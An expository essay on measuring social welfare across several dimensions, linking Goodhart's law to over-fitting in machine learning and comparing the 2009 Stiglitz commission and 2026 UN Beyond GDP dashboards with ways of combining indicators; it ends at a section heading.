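# Evaluating social welfare in several dimensions, and why optimising one metric over-fits it

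## Social welfare, metrics and over-fitting: the basic ideas

Social welfare is how well the members of a society are doing overall. Philosophers and economists disagree about what it means for a person to do well (pleasure, satisfied preferences, or the freedom to lead a life one has reason to value) and about how to combine people's welfare when some gain and others lose. Governments still have to judge it. A finance ministry that chooses between a tax cut and a hospital programme relies on some view of social welfare, even if it has never written that view down.

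A dimension of social welfare is one respect in which a society can do better or worse. Income is one dimension, and others include health, security, company, fairness and the prospects of later generations. An indicator is a number that records a dimension or part of one. Life expectancy is an indicator of health, and national income per head is an indicator of income. National income per head is the total that a country's residents earn in a year from work and property, divided by the population. Most indicators are published in statistical yearbooks and affect nobody. An indicator, or a combination of several, becomes a metric when someone uses it to judge or to steer. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) use the word in much the same sense in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, a short taxonomy of the ways in which metrics fail.

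If the government uses national income to represent welfare as a whole, national income is a proxy. There is some basis for this, since a richer country can pay for clinics and sewers, and other dimensions often improve along with income. But national income leaves out a good deal. When a parent moves an hour from looking after a child to paid work, national income rises by the wage, and the statisticians subtract nothing for the lost hour of care. The total also does not depend on who receives the income. Dimensions that matter to welfare but that the proxy does not depend on are called unmeasured dimensions, even if another office collects figures on them.

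If the government promises four per cent growth a year and promotes the officials who deliver it, national income becomes a target, meaning a metric that people or systems are told, paid or built to raise. How much this matters depends on the optimisation pressure, which is how hard and how long a system searches for ways to raise its target. A minister who praises growth in speeches applies very little pressure, while a ministry that ranks every regulation and every hectare of forest by its effect on national income applies a lot.

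### Over-fitting in machine learning

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which a program, called the model, gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. The model contains adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the model's outputs match the examples. The answers to these examples are already known, and users want good answers on new data, so researchers hold some examples back from training and judge the model on them.

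A model over-fits when it matches its training data in ways that do not carry over to new data. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 1 everywhere, but an imperfect instrument measures 0.9 at x = 0 and 1.1 at x = 0.1. If we use these two measurements as training data for a flat line, which has one parameter, the best fit is y = 1, which misses each measurement by 0.1. A sloping line, which has two parameters, can fit both exactly with y = 0.9 + 2x, but at x = 5 it predicts 10.9 when the true value is still 1.

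Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher, published a slightly larger toy case in 2022. He fitted three models, with 4, 10 and 10,000 parameters, to ten data points, each pairing one input number with one output number. The 4-parameter model ran smoothly among the points but could not pass through all of them. The 10-parameter model passed through every point but swung to extreme values everywhere else. The 10,000-parameter model also passed through every point, but ran smoothly between them.

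The middle model does worst on new points because its 10 parameters are just enough to match the ten data points, with none to spare for keeping the curve under control. Four parameters cannot match all ten points, so the fit is a compromise, and the curve doesn't swing much. Ten parameters can match them in only one way (leaving aside coincidences), so the fitting procedure produces that curve even if it swings widely elsewhere. With 10,000 parameters there are countless solutions, and the usual fitting methods find one with small parameters, which gives a gentle curve.

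*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) describes double descent, a pattern in which the error on new data first falls, then rises, then falls again as the fit to the training data improves. Over-fitting therefore does not simply get worse as models get more powerful. Classical statistical theory did not predict the second fall.

### From models to policy

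In the policy version, the proxy takes the place of the training data, and welfare takes the place of performance on new data. The first efforts to raise national income tend to go into things that also improve welfare, such as protecting a port from flooding. Once those opportunities run out, a ministry that keeps searching will increasingly find policies that raise national income but do little else, or that raise it while harming something unmeasured. Sohl-Dickstein described training in the same way, with the proxy and the goal improving together until the useful similarity between them is exhausted.

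The comparison is not exact. Training data and new data usually record the same quantity and differ by chance, whereas national income omits company and fairness. Whether choosing one dimension is over-fitting in the strict sense needs a separate argument. Machine learning does have a counterpart to the omission, though. As Sohl-Dickstein pointed out, a researcher who wants a model to label images accurately cannot train it on accuracy directly, because the usual training methods need a quantity that changes smoothly and accuracy changes in jumps, so the researcher trains it on a smoother substitute. Training an image classifier therefore involves two substitutions, a sample in place of the world and a convenient score in place of the one that matters. A government that guides its policies by national income is making a substitution more like the second.

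Part of the attraction of the comparison is that machine learning has well-tested remedies for over-fitting, some of which may transfer to policy.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Economists ran into the problem in the 1970s through monetary policy. Central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so from early in the decade many adopted targets for the quantity of money. There are several measures of money, depending on which bank deposits are included, and each country tended to choose the one that had so far had the steadiest relationship with incomes and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the worst affected seemed to be those for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets.

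The British economist Charles Goodhart commented on this at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. His formulation was that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". Manheim and Garrabrant trace the sentence to his paper of that year, *Problems of Monetary Management*, and Goodhart (2006) repeated it when he asked whether Goodhart's law could explain inflation in the euro area. In a first-person account that a blog on central banking reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

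Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the regularity may be genuine and still depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected, so the remark is not a warning about spurious correlations. Using the regularity as an instrument of control changes those institutions and gives people reason to act differently. This mechanism is central to Goodhart's own account, and he notes that it is also the core of the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that relationships estimated under one policy may not survive a change of policy. Goodhart adds that authorities who have announced a target want to show that they met it, and may change their own conduct or overlook manipulation by others.

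Luck may also explain part of what Goodhart saw. If a central bank examines several measures of money and picks the one with the steadiest record, some of that steadiness was probably luck, and the luck will not continue. The chosen measure would then lose more of its steadiness than the others, even if no one reacted to the target. This is over-fitting in the machine-learning sense. Goodhart's 1975 observation alone is not enough to distinguish it from the change in behaviour he had in mind.

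The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion from evaluating social programmes. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) he proposed "pessimistic laws" about any quantitative social indicator. The more an indicator is used in decisions, the more reason people have to tamper with it, and the more likely it is to damage the part of social life it was meant to monitor. One of his examples was Chicago, where people trusted the census but not the vote count, even though the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had hardly any. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had always determined who got jobs, money and power, while until recently almost nobody had used the census for political decisions, so few people had a reason to tamper with it. He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

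Whether Campbell or Goodhart came first depends on which version of Campbell's paper one counts. Campbell presented a version at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974, before Goodhart spoke in Sydney. Dartmouth College issued the paper in December 1976, but writers often cite the date of the journal version, *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (Campbell, 1979). Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, gives Campbell priority and treats the two discoveries as independent.

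The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities. She drew on the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, who had turned Goodhart's remark into a general statement about measures and targets the year before. Her example was the upper-second-class degree, or 2.1. The more universities and students treat it as the expected result, the less it distinguishes one student from another.

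Goodhart later applied his law to machine learning. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, model a forecaster who fits a formula to unmanipulated data and then applies it to people who can, at a cost, alter the facts about themselves that the formula uses. In their model, penalising large parameters, a common guard against over-fitting, itself causes bias once people alter those facts.

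### Three claims that need separating

These wordings make different claims. Goodhart's original is about a statistical relationship. Strathern's is about how informative a measure is, and a measure can become useless as a guide while the thing it measured keeps improving. Only Campbell's second law is about damage to the social process itself. Later writers often slide from saying that a metric is no longer very informative to saying that it is making things worse, but evidence for the first claim is not evidence for the second.

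To illustrate the differences, imagine a country where welfare can be observed as a number, though this is unrealistic. In the past, every 10 points of national income went with 5 points of welfare. The government then makes national income its target and tries harder and harder to raise it.

| National income | Welfare expected from the old relationship | Actual welfare | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
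| 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 110 | 55 | 54 | 1 |
| 120 | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| 130 | 65 | 56 | 9 |
| 140 | 70 | 53 | 17 |
| 150 | 75 | 47 | 28 |

The mildest claim is that the metric rises faster than welfare, so the gap between expected and actual welfare grows. Income and welfare have no common unit, so expected welfare here means the level that the old relationship between them would predict from income. In the table, the gap grows from the first step. Welfare still improves as income rises from 100 to 120, so a government that wants more welfare should keep raising income, but it should discount its income figures when it cites them as evidence of welfare gains.

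A stronger claim is that welfare stops rising. Between 120 and 130, the government's effort improves only the metric. The strongest claim is that welfare falls as the metric rises, which happens here from 130 onwards. This is proxy failure, and a government that could see the third column would stop before reaching it. Sohl-Dickstein called this third case the strong version of Goodhart's law. He distinguished it from over-fitting, which in his usage requires only that the proxy come to look better than the goal. In one place he went further and described the goal as ending up much worse than if nobody had optimised at all. In the invented country, this happens only in the last row, where welfare drops below its starting value of 50.

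He regarded the fall as extremely common in machine learning. He extended the argument to societies by analogy, listing examples such as schools that teach to standardised tests, and conceded that these were "possibly facile".

Mathematical papers on Goodhart's law define similar terms differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the law weak when further optimisation of the metric is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. Their formal test uses the correlation between the metric and the goal among only the options that score highest on the metric. A correlation near zero is the weak case, and a negative one is the strong case. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, also consider the goal's expected value as optimisation continues. In their weak case it stays below its maximum, and in their strong case it falls all the way to its minimum.

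They also add a benign case, in which the correlation between metric and goal falls to zero among the top options but the goal still rises to its maximum. Optimising a metric can therefore lead to a good outcome even when the metric completely fails Strathern's test. In the invented country, the national income figure would no longer help anyone choose between the best policies, but all of those policies would be better than the old ones.

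Manheim and Garrabrant hold that some divergence at the extremes is unavoidable with any inexact metric. Welfare stops rising, or falls, only under further conditions. The later sections cover when each of the three claims holds.

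## Choosing which dimensions to evaluate

An evaluator who does not want to rely on national income alone has to decide what else to look at. There is more than one candidate, for three reasons. A person can have plenty of one good, such as health, friendship or interesting work, and little of another. A given amount of any good can reach everyone in a society or only a few. And the people alive today can live well in ways that leave later generations worse off.

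These reasons do not depend on each other. Suppose welfare were nothing but pleasure, and we could measure it exactly. A village where ten people have 5 units each would have the same total as a village where one person has 50 and the other nine have none, but most evaluators would want to know which village they were looking at. The total could also be high in a village that was living off the sale of its last forest. The philosophical debate over whether welfare is one thing or several concerns only the goods within a life, so evaluators have to consider distribution and the future whichever side is right.

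### Is a person's welfare one thing or several?

Monists hold that only one kind of thing makes a life go well for the person living it. Hedonists say it is pleasure, and preference theorists say it is getting what one wants. On either view, health and income matter because they cause the one good. Pluralists hold that several things are good for a person in their own right, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement. Derek Parfit named views of this kind objective-list theories in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

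The monist's best argument is that there should be a reason why friendship and knowledge are on the list and owning a large stamp collection is not. Monism offers one, since people generally enjoy or want friendship and knowledge. It is also hard to see how friends improve the life of someone who gets no pleasure from them and would rather be alone. Monism helps with trade-offs too, because an evaluator choosing between a clinic and a library can ask which produces more of the one good.

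Pluralists reply that every theory leaves something unexplained. A hedonist can't explain why pleasure is good either, and it isn't obvious that leaving five goods unexplained is worse than leaving one. Goods can also be compared without a common ingredient. An employer can rank candidates on experience and honesty without believing that both reduce to some third quality, although the ranking may be rough.

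The best argument for pluralism is that a life can contain plenty of the one good and still seem to be going badly. Amartya Sen gave the version that matters most for policy in "Equality of What?", a 1979 lecture at Stanford. He imagined a disabled man with a cheerful temperament. An evaluator who looks only at pleasure finds him no worse off than his neighbours and gives him no extra help. An evaluator who looks only at income may find the same, although the man has to spend part of his income on getting around and his neighbours don't. Sen proposed looking instead at what the man is able to do, such as move about and take part in the life of his community.

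Sen and others developed this into the capability approach, in which a person's functionings are what they actually do and are, and their capability is the range of functionings open to them. Someone who is fasting may be as undernourished as someone who is starving, but only the person fasting could choose to eat. For a country, the approach treats development as "expanding the real freedoms that people enjoy". Castro and Prasad's *Is GDP an adequate measure of development?* opens its case for alternatives to income with this line from Sen.

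Monists can reply to the case of the cheerful man. A hedonist can say that he really is doing well, and that we are troubled by the unfairness of leaving him to pay for his own transport, which is a matter of distribution. A preference theorist can say that he would presumably like to be able to walk, so he has an unsatisfied preference, which counts as a loss under the theory. This second reply is harder to make when people have stopped wanting what they cannot have. The theorist can then appeal to what they would want if they were fully informed and had not adapted to hardship. But nobody can observe those preferences, and an evaluator who tries to guess them will probably end up consulting something very like the pluralist's list.

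Pluralists also need to explain how being better in one respect relates to being better overall. "Dimensions of Value" (*Noûs*, 2024), by Brian Hedden and Daniel Muñoz, defends Strong Pareto, the principle that if one thing is better than another along some dimension and at least as good along all the others, it is better overall. An evaluator can use this principle to test whether a quantity is itself a dimension of value. If the quantity can rise while everything else stays as good as before, and the society is no better for it, then it is not. Health seems to pass this test, but hospital spending fails, because a country that spends more on hospitals and gets no more health, comfort or security from it has not improved.

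### Why a monist still needs several indicators

No instrument measures pleasure or satisfied preferences directly. Surveys that ask people how satisfied they are with their lives come closest, but the answers depend on the wording of the question and on what people have got used to, and infants and future generations can't answer. Economists also infer preferences from what people buy. This works for bread but much less well for clean air or trustworthy neighbours, which people don't buy directly.

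A monist who advises a government therefore has to track the causes of welfare, such as health, income, safety and company, and starts with much the same list as a pluralist. If research showed that company had no effect on pleasure, a monist who values only pleasure would drop it, while a pluralist who thinks company is good in itself would keep it. The two would also defend different weights when combining the indicators.

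### A society small enough to compute

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated society in which monism is true by construction. Its members are computer programs, called agents, that move around a map collecting apples. Each agent learns by trial and error to increase its own reward, which comes only from apples. An apple is more likely to grow back when other apples are nearby. The chance at each step is 10 per cent when more than four apples remain close by, 1 per cent when only one or two remain, and zero when none do. If the agents strip a patch bare, it stays bare until the game resets after 1,000 steps. Each agent can also fire a beam that removes another agent from the game for 25 steps. The beam doesn't directly change anyone's reward, but a removed agent cannot collect apples.

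Perolat and colleagues state that no single number can adequately track the state of such a system, and they use four:

- **Efficiency** is the number of apples that all the agents collect in a game, divided by the number of steps.
- **Equality** is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. To compute the coefficient, take the difference in apples between each agent and every other agent, add up all these differences (so that each pair counts twice), and divide by twice the number of agents times the total number of apples.
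- **Sustainability** is the average step at which an agent collects its apples, averaged over the agents. If the apples run out early, the figure is low.
- **Peace** is the average number of agents that are in the game, and not serving a time-out, at any step.

An invented case with two agents and ten steps shows how these work. Under "rush", each agent takes an apple at steps 1, 2 and 3, and then no apples are left. Under "restraint", each takes an apple at steps 2, 4, 6 and 8. Under "exclusion", one agent keeps the other out of the game for six of the ten steps and takes six apples to the other's two.

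| | Efficiency | Equality | Sustainability | Peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 0.6 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Restraint | 0.8 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Exclusion | 0.8 | 0.75 | 5 | 1.4 |

The excluding agent collects at steps 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and the other at steps 5 and 6. Efficiency and sustainability do not distinguish restraint from exclusion, nor do equality and peace distinguish restraint from the rush.

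Something similar happened in the experiments. At first the agents moved at random and picked up whatever apples they came across, and efficiency was already close to its peak. The agents found no use for the beam and soon stopped firing it, so peace rose. Sustainability slipped as they got better at finding apples. After about 900 games they had become so good at harvesting that they stripped the map about halfway through each game. Sustainability and efficiency both collapsed, and at the low point the agents collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random.

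From about the 1,500th game, efficiency and sustainability recovered, eventually slightly exceeding their original levels. The agents had learned to shoot each other rather than to harvest with restraint. At first they did so only when apples were scarce, but later they also did so when apples were plentiful, and peace fell steadily. With fewer agents harvesting at any moment, the apples had time to grow back. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often exhausted the apples before the end of the game, and sustainability finished considerably lower.

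The equality experiments used four maps that differed in how easily an agent could defend a territory. Inequality was higher where walls left a region with a single entrance. The first agent to learn to keep the others out took most of the apples, sometimes for a long time. On one map, where some regions were richer than others, the other agents never caught up. Learning first gave no such advantage on the maps with extra entrances or no walls.

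Efficiency was similar early and late in training, although the agents left each other alone in one period and fought constantly in the other. This supports the claim that one number cannot describe the system. A single number could still rank the system's states, if someone were willing to put weights on the four measures.

The four measures also matter for different reasons. Only apples reward the agents, so efficiency measures everything that is good for them, and equality measures how evenly it is distributed. Peace matters only because fighting loses the agents apples, unless the evaluator thinks that fighting is bad in itself. Sustainability is better understood as an indicator of conservation, and it is reliable only as long as nobody is trying to raise it. If both agents in the invented case sat idle for five steps and then stripped the field at steps 6, 7 and 8, sustainability would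 rise to 7, higher than under restraint, but they would collect no more apples than in the rush.

Perolat and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out a great deal. Its agents cannot bargain, persuade each other or appeal to an official, as human communities usually do to manage a fishery or a pasture.

### Ways of drawing up a list

Somebody has to choose the list of dimensions for a real society, and whatever it omits becomes an unmeasured dimension once a government uses it to guide policy. One way to choose is by philosophical argument. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who developed the capability approach alongside Sen, drew up a list of ten central capabilities, including bodily health, play, and control over one's political and material environment. A philosopher can argue for a good that few people are asking for, such as girls' schooling in a place where custom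 is against it. But careful philosophers produce different lists. Sen declined to endorse a fixed one because he thought each society should choose its own through public discussion.

In 2010 and 2011, Britain's statistical office held a national debate on what mattered to people and received about 34,000 responses. People who take part in such a debate have more reason to accept the resulting list of dimensions than those who don't, and children and future generations have to rely on others to speak for them.

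Researchers can also use surveys to find out how people would trade one aspect of well-being against another. "Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction" (2014), by Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz and colleagues, used this approach. They compiled a long list of aspects of well-being from psychology, philosophy and economics, and had about 4,600 Americans choose between pairs of options that differed in several aspects at once. The respondents put a high value on happiness and life satisfaction, but also on family, health, security, values and freedoms. This counts against using life satisfaction as the only measure, at least for a preference theorist, because people say they would give up some of it for other things. However, the choices were hypothetical, and the researchers had to compile the list beforehand, so the method is better for shortening a list than for finding what it omits.

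Governments most often turn to expert commissions, which can draw on all of these methods and check whether the data exist. Alkire, Evans and Foster (2025) set out eight criteria for judging the indicators in a framework that goes beyond gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what a country produces in a year). They conclude that such a framework should include measures that count how many deprivations a person suffers at once. An average for each dimension cannot show, for example, whether the people without schooling also lack clean water.

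### Two expert lists, from 2009 and 2026

The American economist Joseph Stiglitz led the best-known commission on how nations could improve their metrics, together with Sen and the French economist Jean-Paul Fitoussi. In Scientific American's *GDP Is the Wrong Tool for Measuring What Matters*, Stiglitz recalls that the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, asked him in January 2008 to chair it. The commission's 2009 report named eight dimensions of quality of life and made twelve recommendations, but left the choice of specific indicators to others. It asked statisticians to record inequality in every dimension and to assess sustainability separately from present well-being.

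The UN's list came 17 years later. In the Pact for the Future (2024), the UN's members committed themselves to developing measures of progress that complement and go beyond GDP, and in May 2025 the Secretary-General appointed fourteen experts to propose them. The economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig chaired the group, and Stiglitz was a member. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP's *Counting What Counts* (2026) proposes a dashboard, which is a set of indicators reported side by side without being added up. It has 31 indicators in four parts, and three of the parts correspond to the three reasons for having more than one dimension:

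- Current well-being has 14 indicators, which cover the goods within a life.
- Equity and inclusion has six, which cover distribution. They are the wealth share of the richest 1 per cent, the Gini index for income, the poverty rate, women's hourly earnings relative to men's, rural access to roads, and an index of overlapping deprivations.
- Sustainability and resilience has six, which cover what the present generation passes on. They record machinery and buildings, young people outside work and training, years of life lost to early death, trust in other people, confidence in the civil service, and natural assets such as soil and water.

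The remaining five indicators cover what the group calls the foundational principles of peace, human rights and respect for the planet. They measure deaths in conflict, discrimination, violence by intimate partners, greenhouse gas emissions and the state of biodiversity. The group holds that the planet has value apart from its use to people, which goes beyond social welfare as most economists understand it. It also has a practical reason for recording environmental limits separately. If an evaluator adds different kinds of capital together, the value of new factories can hide the loss of a forest. The group calls this a "sustainability mirage".

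For current well-being, the 2026 domains line up fairly well with the 2009 dimensions.

| Dimension in the 2009 report | Nearest domain in 2026 | Indicators in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Material living standards | Material conditions and work | Household disposable income per head |
| Personal activities, including work | Material conditions and work | Underused labour; share of time spent on unpaid housework and care |
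| Health | Health | Healthy life expectancy; share of babies with low birthweight |
| Education | Education | Basic proficiency in reading and mathematics; computer skills |
| Political voice and governance | Quality of institutions | Satisfaction with the last use of a public service |
| Social connections and relationships | Social cohesion | Share of people who felt lonely for much of the previous day |
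| Environment | Environmental quality | Fine particles in city air; safe drinking water |
| Economic and physical insecurity | Security | Homicide rate; feeling safe when walking alone after dark |
| None (a way of measuring, recommended throughout) | Subjective well-being | Life satisfaction |

The biggest difference is political voice. None of the 31 indicators measures whether people can vote in a fair election, publish criticism or join a protest. A government that jailed its opponents could still score well on institutions if it issued passports efficiently. The group says that some violations, such as torture and forced disappearance, cannot meaningfully be reduced to metrics, and it wants other forms of monitoring alongside the indicators. It also reports that many people it consulted warned against politically sensitive indicators, which may partly explain the omission. Economic insecurity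 also gets less coverage. The two security indicators are about crime, and no indicator directly measures the risk of financial ruin from illness or old age.

Life satisfaction, by contrast, now has a domain of its own. The group argues that people's perceptions often differ from the objective indicators, so asking them captures something the other figures miss. The group doesn't give life satisfaction priority over the other 30 indicators, though a hedonist might treat those as evidence about it.

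The group says it chose its eight domains of current well-being because they have strong empirical backing, other frameworks consistently include them, and policy can influence them. It looked for indicators with agreed methods, regular publication and wide coverage. Close to half of them come from the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 goals that UN members adopted in 2015, so many countries already collect the figures. The dashboard includes only outcomes and leaves out what the group calls enablers, such as research and state capacity. The earlier framework in the United Nations' *Valuing What Counts* (2023) had as many process elements as outcomes. Leaving out enablers is in line with the Strong Pareto test, since more research is not progress if it improves nothing.

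These are sensible rules for a list that nearly two hundred countries are supposed to use, but choosing indicators that already exist favours dimensions that statisticians took an interest in earlier. The group concedes that its indicators do not fully capture mental health and that social cohesion is more than the absence of loneliness. Even the existing data can be limited. Figures on intimate partner violence cover nearly 80 per cent of countries, but only for 2018.

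The resemblance between the two lists is also weaker evidence that they contain the right dimensions than it would be if the two groups had worked separately. The 2026 group built openly on the 2009 report, counted a domain's inclusion in earlier frameworks in its favour, and had the earlier commission's chair among its members.

The group could not agree on a headline number to publish beside the dashboard, and choosing between one number and many raises other problems.

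### What UN members have done with the report

The UN launched the report in New York on 7 May 2026 (the date given in EfD's *Beyond GDP*). The launch was also the members' first consultation on the report, and most delegations had had the text for only a few days. According to a machine-generated United Nations transcript, nearly every speaker welcomed the general aim, and much of the disagreement was about what the indicators would be used for.

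Lenders and donors use income per head to help decide which countries qualify for cheap loans. United Nations University's *The UN Beyond GDP Intergovernmental Process* (2026) traces much of the political momentum for new measures to efforts to reform development finance. The Philippines, speaking for a group of middle-income countries, said the initiative was valuable partly because it could inform access to financing. New Zealand, speaking also for Canada and Australia, did not see that as the dashboard's main purpose and said other tools already existed for it. One is the Multidimensional Vulnerability Index, which records how exposed a country is to shocks. Palau, speaking for the small island states, asked the other members not to reopen or duplicate that index.

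Pakistan's delegate made the most detailed objections to the list itself, asking why the group had put peace, human rights and respect for the planet above everything else, and pointing out that conflict deaths are a narrow measure of peace. The delegate also argued that the environmental indicators could count against the development of countries that had contributed least to global emissions, and that members could not judge the dashboard until they knew how lenders would weigh and interpret it.

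The objection about peace is strong on its merits, since a country under occupation can go a year without a death in fighting. The argument over finance suggests a more general problem. When a list of dimensions may decide who gets cheap credit, each government has a reason to favour those on which its country looks deserving, and this can distort the choice of dimensions before anyone has turned an indicator into a target. Such a government may still be right about what is missing, and poorer countries have good grounds for saying that income does not reflect their exposure to storms and debt. But an evaluator cannot treat agreement among governments as evidence that a list covers what matters to welfare.

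Members also disagreed about procedure. New Zealand's group wanted the UN Statistical Commission, the members' forum for statistical standards, to take over the dashboard, and thought renegotiating it in the General Assembly would achieve little. The group proposed finishing before the 2027 summit on the Sustainable Development Goals. The European Union asked for a detailed roadmap and an unhurried timetable. The African Group stressed that many countries would need help collecting the data. The expert group had asked governments to set up national versions of the dashboard by 2027, but Pakistan doubted the statistics would be ready in time.

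The talks have moved slowly since then. Spain and Guyana are running them, and the United Nations has asked interested parties to contribute to an "elements paper", a list of points that an agreement might contain. In September 2026 the UN's *Briefs and reports* page had guiding questions for the paper but not the paper itself. IISD, a research institute that covers UN meetings, reported that participants at an event held alongside the UN's annual forum on sustainable development called for a move from analysis to implementation.

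National politics has so far changed little. The Point's *UN takes a step towards ending GDP era*, an Australian explainer from August, notes that the country's treasurer still treated GDP growth as the sign of a healthy economy in his budget speech, about a week after the report appeared. Australia already has its own framework for tracking health, housing and social connection, as New Zealand's delegate had told the UN.

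## Combining the dimensions or reporting them side by side

Suppose a government must choose between three policies, and its statisticians have scored the expected result of each from 0 to 10 on income, health and company.

| Policy | Income | Health | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 8 | 4 |

Even if everyone accepts these invented scores, the evaluator can't say which policy is best, because A leads on income, B on company and C on health.

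### Ranking only the clear cases

The most cautious approach is to rank policies by Strong Pareto alone. One policy dominates another if it is better on some dimension and no worse on the rest. A fourth policy with scores of 5, 4 and 3 would be worse than A on income and no better on anything else, so the evaluator could discard it. But none of A, B and C dominates another, so they stay unranked against each other. A ranking that leaves some pairs unranked is called a partial ordering.

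Sen, who long defended partial orderings, pointed out that evaluators can often extend them. People who disagree about exact weights may agree on a range. Suppose everyone accepts a weighted average in which company gets 25 per cent of the weight, health gets between 40 and 45 per cent, and income gets the rest. With health at 40 per cent, A scores 5.5, C scores 5.25 and B scores 5. With health at 45 per cent, A scores 5.25, C scores 5.5 and B scores 5. B comes last throughout the range, so the evaluator can drop it and report that the choice between A and C depends on the weight of health.

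*Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness* (Miyagishima and Yoshida, 2026) applies this approach to disagreements about how much inequality matters, which arise in global environmental policy and pandemic responses. It keeps the principles that most people accept, such as that a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if it doesn't reverse their positions, and allows some pairs of options to remain unranked.

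The economist Kenneth Arrow objected in 1995 that a concept of freedom has no operational meaning unless it yields a complete ranking. Sen saw no great merit in insisting on a complete ranking in every case. Sen's position suits an evaluator, who can honestly report that two policies can't be ranked. But a minister still has to choose between them, and a partial ranking doesn't help with that choice.

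### Dashboards

A dashboard would give the government the table above and leave readers to weigh the dimensions themselves. The UN's expert group settled for this in 2026. A dashboard keeps every figure in the table visible, and people with different values can all use it.

Reporting the dimensions side by side may also have less influence than combining them. Mahbub ul Haq, the Pakistani economist who launched the UN's Human Development Reports, was at first unsure about publishing a crude index. According to an obituary in The Independent, he came to think that a set of tables could never break the dominance of gross national product, because people would go back to it whenever they wanted a summary. He decided that he needed "just one number", as crude as gross national product but taking more account of the social side of life.

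Dashboards also make it easy to defend almost any result. A government can defend choosing A by pointing to income, or choosing C by pointing to health. The American economist Michael Jensen made a similar complaint about companies in 2001, arguing that managers told to serve shareholders, staff, customers and the community all at once have no way to decide between those groups, and that nobody can hold the managers to account.

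The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, tried a compromise in 2011 with its Better Life Index. The index scores countries on several dimensions, and visitors to its website set the weights themselves. Each visitor gets a complete ranking, but newspapers have no single ranking to report.

### Letting the dimensions vote

An evaluator who wants a complete ranking without choosing weights could compare the options in pairs and rank higher whichever does better on most dimensions. B and C both beat A on health and company, and B beats C on income and company, so the majority order is B, C, A.

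This works only because of these particular scores. If A's health score were 6 instead of 4, A would beat B on income and health, B would beat C on income and company, and C would beat A on health and company. Every policy would then lose to another, so none would be best.

Arrow proved in 1951 that no other way of counting votes avoids every problem of this kind. His theorem is about voters, but the proof doesn't depend on the rankings belonging to people, so it applies to dimensions as well. If there are at least three options, and the rule uses only the order in which each dimension ranks them, it cannot meet all of these conditions:

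- It produces a complete and consistent ranking, whatever the separate orders are.
- An option that is better on every dimension ranks higher overall.
- The ranking of two options depends only on how the dimensions rank those two.
- No single dimension always decides the result.

One response is to give up completeness, as Sen did. Another is to let one dimension decide, for instance by ranking on health and using income only to break ties, but then the evaluator would sacrifice any amount of income for the smallest gain in health. Most evaluators use the sizes of the scores as well as their order. A leads B by four points on income and trails it by only one on health, but a vote counts only which of them leads on each dimension. To use the sizes of these leads, the evaluator needs a way to compare gains on different dimensions.

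### Composite indices and their weights

A composite index is one number computed from several indicators by a stated formula and weights. Three ordinary formulas give these results:

| Policy | Plain average | Geometric mean | Average with half the weight on health |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (9 + 4 + 3) / 3 = **5.33** | ∛(9 × 4 × 3) = ∛108 = 4.76 | 2.25 + 2 + 0.75 = 5.00 |
| B | (5 + 5 + 5) / 3 = 5.00 | ∛(5 × 5 × 5) = ∛125 = **5.00** | 1.25 + 2.5 + 1.25 = 5.00 |
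| C | (3 + 8 + 4) / 3 = 5.00 | ∛(3 × 8 × 4) = ∛96 = 4.58 | 0.75 + 4 + 1 = **5.75** |

A comes first on the plain average, B on the geometric mean, and C when health gets half the weight. In a plain average, a point on one dimension always makes up for a point on another, so A's high income compensates for its lack of company. The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the root, which favours balanced scores. At A, losing a point of income cuts the product by a ninth, while losing a point of company cuts it by a third. A point of company is therefore worth about three points of income at A, but the two are worth the same at B.

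Changing the weights can change the winner even when the formula stays the same. In a weighted average, A wins if income gets half the weight (6.25), C wins if health does (5.75), and B wins if company does (5, against 4.75 for each of the others). An official who already favours one of the three can therefore find a respectable index that ranks it first.

The choice of scale also affects the ranking. If the statisticians doubled every health score, the plain average would favour C, just as if they had doubled the weight on health. "Equal weights" are therefore equal only relative to a chosen scale. The geometric mean avoids this problem, since doubling every health score doubles all three products and does not change their order. But its ranking can change depending on where the scale starts. If the statisticians took two points off every income score because they thought the zero was too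 low, the products would be 84 for A, 75 for B and 32 for C, and A would overtake B. The plain averages would all fall by the same amount, so their order would not change.

### The Human Development Index

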